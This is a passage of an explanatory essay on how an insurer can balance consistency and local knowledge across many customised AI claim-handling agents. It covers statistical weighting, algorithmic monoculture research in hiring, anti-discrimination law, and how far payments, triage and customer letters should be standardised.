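When the aim is accuracy, the insurer can calculate how far to trust local adjustments. Suppose it has a standard payment for each kind of damage, and let *θ* be the amount by which the right payment in one area differs from the standard. Across areas, *θ* averages zero and has variance τ², which measures the true local differences. A builder who customises an agent doesn't know *θ* exactly, and adjusts the payment by *θ* + *e*. The error *e* also averages zero, and its variance ν² measures the noise that customising adds.

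A uniform rule ignores *θ*, so its average squared error is τ². Full customising gets *θ* right but adds *e*, so its average squared error is ν². The insurer can also apply only a fraction *w* of the builder's adjustment. The error is then:

*w*(*θ* + *e*) − *θ* = *we* − (1 − *w*)*θ*

If *e* and *θ* are unrelated, the average squared error is:

*w*²ν² + (1 − *w*)²τ²

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives 2*w*ν² = 2(1 − *w*)τ², so the best weight is:

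*w* = τ² / (τ² + ν²)

With this weight, the average squared error is τ²ν² / (τ² + ν²), which is always smaller than both τ² and ν². In thousands of dollars, if τ is 2 and ν is 3, the results are:

| Policy | Weight on the local adjustment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | 0 | 4 |
| Full customising | 1 | 9 |
| Best compromise | 4/13 = 0.31 | 36/13 = 2.77 |

Suppose the standard payment for a floor is $8,500 and handler 22's price list suggests $11,500 on the coast. With a weight of 0.31, the agent adds about $920 of the $3,000 difference and recommends $9,420. If handler 22 collects enough invoices to reduce ν to 1, the weight rises to 0.8 and the recommendation to $10,900.

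The calculation assumes that the standard payment is right on average. If it is wrong by *b*, the uniform rule's mean squared error is τ² + *b*². An error of $800 raises that figure from 4 to 4.64, well below the 9 for full customising. An error of $3,000 raises it to 13, which makes full customising better. The calculation also assumes that the builders' errors average out, but they won't if every builder relies on the base model's outdated prices. Finally, it uses one ν for everybody, although a handler with three storms' worth of invoices deserves more weight than one who is guessing.

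To estimate τ², the insurer needs claims from each area that have reference payments. It averages the gap between the reference and standard payments in each area. It then takes the variance of those averages and subtracts the part due to chance, as it did for level noise. If the variance is 5 and chance accounts for 1, τ² is 4. For ν², the insurer does the same with the gap between the customised agents' payments and the reference payments. If that variance is 10 and chance accounts for 1, ν² is 9.

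Comparing the agents with each other can't replace the reference payments. The variance of the builders' adjustments, τ² + ν² = 13, would be the same if τ were 3 and ν were 2, but the best weight would be 0.69 instead of 0.31.

The formula also treats inconsistency as bad only because it makes payments less accurate. An insurer that values equal treatment for its own sake can count the noise twice, by replacing ν² with 2ν² when it chooses the weight. The weight then falls to 0.18. The average squared error rises by 7%, from 2.77 to 2.98, but the noise that reaches customers, *w*²ν², falls by about two-thirds, from 0.85 to 0.30. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for payments under a contract.

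### A test for one difference

A claimant who got $6,000 when a neighbour got $9,000 won't care about averages. For a single difference like this, the insurer can ask:

1. Which fact explains the difference?
2. Has the company approved that fact as relevant?
3. Would the company defend the difference to the person who got less?

The difference is justified if the neighbour's policy replaces old items with new ones. It isn't justified if the only explanation is that handler 7 wrote a five-year rule, because that is a fact about the agent rather than the claim. Handler 22's coastal prices are justified if the company has checked the price list and adopted it for every handler's coastal claims.

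The second question raises the problem of who decides which facts count. Hofer and colleagues point out that "treat similar offenders alike" gives no guidance until somebody says what makes offenders similar. People disagree, for example, about whether an offender's chance of rehabilitation should count. Hofer and colleagues use the Sentencing Commission's list of relevant facts because the law makes the Commission responsible for it. But they warn that judging old sentences by the new list can "stack the deck" in favour of finding that the guidelines worked. The insurer should likewise name the people who approve the relevant facts, and shouldn't claim an improvement just because last year's payments don't fit this year's list.

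A fact can predict costs and still be an unacceptable basis for setting prices. Since December 2012, for example, insurers in the European Union haven't been allowed to charge men and women different premiums, even where their average claims differ.

Agents can also give an approved fact different weights. Two agents might both deduct for wear, but one deducts 10% and the other a third. The first question therefore has to cover the size of the difference as well as its direction.

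The third question is useful when a fact seems acceptable but the agent's use of it may not be. For example, an agent might offer less to customers who have never appealed. "Claims history" may be on the approved list, but no manager would want to explain that use of it to a customer.

### When everybody gets the same error

The main objection to uniform systems is that they repeat their mistakes. When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

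In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two firms that each hire one person, using either their own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking that both can share. As Hedden and Raghavan explain, each firm may do better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, but the two hires can be worse on average than if both firms had used their own rankings. This is because the second firm to choose gets the runner-up from a shared list whose mistakes have already affected the first firm, whereas its own ranking would give it the top remaining candidate from a fresh list.

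The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors, including Deborah Hellman, object that if all firms use the same algorithm, the same mistake can shut a person out everywhere. Normally, someone whom one firm's algorithm rejects can try another firm.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If three people apply for two jobs, one will be unemployed however the firms choose. They add that a single system is easier to check for discrimination, because the results follow directly from one ranking. Raghavan helped write both the 2021 model and this defence.

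The reply about jobs doesn't help an insurer, because claims don't compete for a fixed number of payments. An agent that wrongly refuses one type of claim can refuse every claim of that type. Suppose agents wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims, and 1,000 customers each make three valid claims over the years. The table compares a uniform system that always refuses the same customers, perhaps because it can't match their addresses to its records, with agents that make independent mistakes:

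| | Uniform system | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 300 | 300 |
| Customers refused at least once | 100 | 271 |
| Customers refused all three times | 100 | 1 |

Losing three valid claims could ruin a family, so the uniform system probably does more harm while the mistake lasts. But the mistake leaves a clearer pattern for an investigator to find, and the insurer can correct it in one place. Forty agents on one base model also share some errors, so their customers could face inconsistent decisions and still be refused repeatedly.

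The best evidence on real decisions comes from hiring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a separate algorithm trained for each position used their scores to recommend them or not. On average, the algorithms didn't recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers typically rejected those applicants without further review.

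Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each result were independent and had the average rejection rate, the figure would be about 3%. Among people who applied to ten, 4% got none, which was also more than independent results would produce. Bommasani and colleagues then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's algorithms, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants would need to try 25 positions to bring the share with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the results were independent.

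Some of these repeated rejections may have been correct, because a person badly suited to one job may be badly suited to similar ones. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American companies, in which repeated rejections were about as common as would be expected by chance. But the experiment's designers had made the résumés equally appealing, which removed a normal reason for several employers to reject the same person. The vendor also reused a person's game scores for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect several applications even if the algorithms were quite different. Similarly, a poor photograph in a claim file could mislead every agent that reads the file.

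Using different language models may not prevent unequal exclusion. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases across models lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

Uniformity has some benefits for applicants too. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm could hire one person. When all the firms used the same model, the people who got jobs tended to get ones they preferred, because they had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, but seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Inconsistent decisions reward people who are able to keep trying. If forty agents' payments for a floor have a standard deviation of $3,000, a claimant who got three of them to assess it and kept the highest figure would receive about $2,500 more on average than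 from a single assessment.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. However, total welfare can be high even when the same few people lose out every time.

Creel's preferred remedy is for individual firms to add some randomness to their decisions. This makes sense for job applications, where many candidates are about equally good. For payments under a contract, it would bring back the noise the insurer has been trying to remove. The insurer would do better to send appeals to a person who hasn't seen the agent's answer and to check a random sample of refusals.

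Hedden and Raghavan's simulations suggest a way to keep much of the local knowledge. The best hiring results came from a shared ranking that averaged every firm's separate estimates. Separate rankings came a close second, and a shared ranking based on a single estimate was further behind. The insurer could pool its handlers' price lists, check them against invoices, and give every agent the resulting table of prices by region. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance. A table of 200 regional prices is detailed, but it is still a rule because its prices are set in advance, and two agents that read it will find the same price for the same town.

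### What the law requires

American insurance law comes closest to requiring companies to treat similar customers alike when they set premiums. States generally forbid "unfair discrimination" in ordinary personal insurance, which includes charging different premiums to people who present the same risk. An insurer could therefore face legal trouble if two of its underwriting agents quote very different prices for the same house.

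Rules on claims are usually less direct. California forbids insurers to discriminate in settlements by characteristics such as age, race or income, or by where the property is. An insurer can probably use a price list based on real repair costs, but it can't pay less simply because of a postcode. California also bars insurers from deducting wear from the cost of repair labour. Handler 7's agent takes a third off the whole quote, so it would probably break that rule whenever the quote includes labour for fitting the floor.

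The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing claims of disparate impact, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but does more harm to one group, as a rule against paper receipts might do to older customers. That year the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also removed or narrowed three protections in the regulation that implements the Act. Two organisations sued over the Bureau's changes on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing them. Lenders still need to check their decisions, because the Act still applies and the court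 could restore the protections.

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including judging people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and emergency medical triage, but not settling a claim for a floor. High-risk systems must be suitably accurate and perform consistently throughout their lives, but the Act doesn't require two different systems to agree. Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the date when duties for high-risk systems begin, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so companies need to check which date applies to them.

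Britain's financial regulator requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly. Its Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, also requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results than others.

Most of these laws target differences between groups, so a company could obey them and still pay two similar customers very different amounts by chance. A company with many agents also has to decide whether to measure group differences across all its agents or for each one. American employment guidance treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all of pymetrics's positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black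 applicants. They note that official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms doesn't address the distinction between overall and per-position results.

The same problem could go unnoticed among the insurer's agents. One agent might treat older claimants harshly and another treat them generously, making the company's average look fair. The insurer should test each agent separately, preferably on claims that are identical except for the claimant's details, because one agent's ordinary caseload may include too few people from each group to compare.

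### Claim payments, triage and letters

Claim payments need the most consistency because the customer has a contract, the decision is about money, and neighbours compare results. The company should set the same deduction for wear and the same definition of "reasonable cost" for every agent. Local prices should still affect the payment, but through the shared regional table, with new invoices getting more weight as they accumulate. A handler who finds something the rule doesn't cover, such as the resealed floor, should be able to depart from it and record why. If the same reason keeps appearing, the company can add it to the rule.

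Everybody should use the same scale of urgency for triage, which means deciding which claims to deal with first. A family without a roof is equally urgent wherever it lives. But after a storm, the coastal office may have 300 urgent claims and enough surveyors for 30 visits a day, while an inland office has 20 claims and can make ten visits. If each office sets its own cut-off, a claim with a score of 80 might get a visit tomorrow inland and next week on the coast.

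The number of surveyors explains this difference, but the insurer would struggle to defend it to the coastal family. It resembles the differences in hospital care that Wennberg traced to the number of beds. A common scale lets managers see the problem and send inland surveyors to the coast, whereas the two queues might look equally urgent if each office used its own scale. The insurer also has to compare the agents' skill before imposing a common cut-off, because the pneumonia example showed that a less skilled decision-maker can do more harm with a strict cut-off.

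Triage can also give some people more help than others. Someone who depends on electrical medical equipment should move up the queue after a power cut. The insurer should include that need in the common scale, so that the person's place doesn't depend on whether one handler thought of it.

Letters to customers can vary much more. Every letter that asks for missing documents should give the same deadline and describe the customer's rights correctly. The tone, language and examples can differ, because a clumsy paragraph does far less damage than a wrong payment, and the insurer can compare the letters to learn which ones work.

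Suppose each of the forty handlers' agents writes its own version of the letter, and the versions' true reply rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The insurer sends each version to 500 randomly chosen customers. Picking the version with the most replies should raise the reply rate to about 50%, after allowing for the luck in that version's result. The gain will be smaller if the agents write similar letters. Some similarity is likely, because the agents share a base model and because generic agents have made people's choices more alike in other experiments.

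This works for requests for documents because a reply helps both the customer and the company. The insurer shouldn't use the same contest to find the refusal letter that produces the fewest appeals. That letter might explain the decision most clearly, or it might be the most effective at discouraging people with valid claims from appealing.
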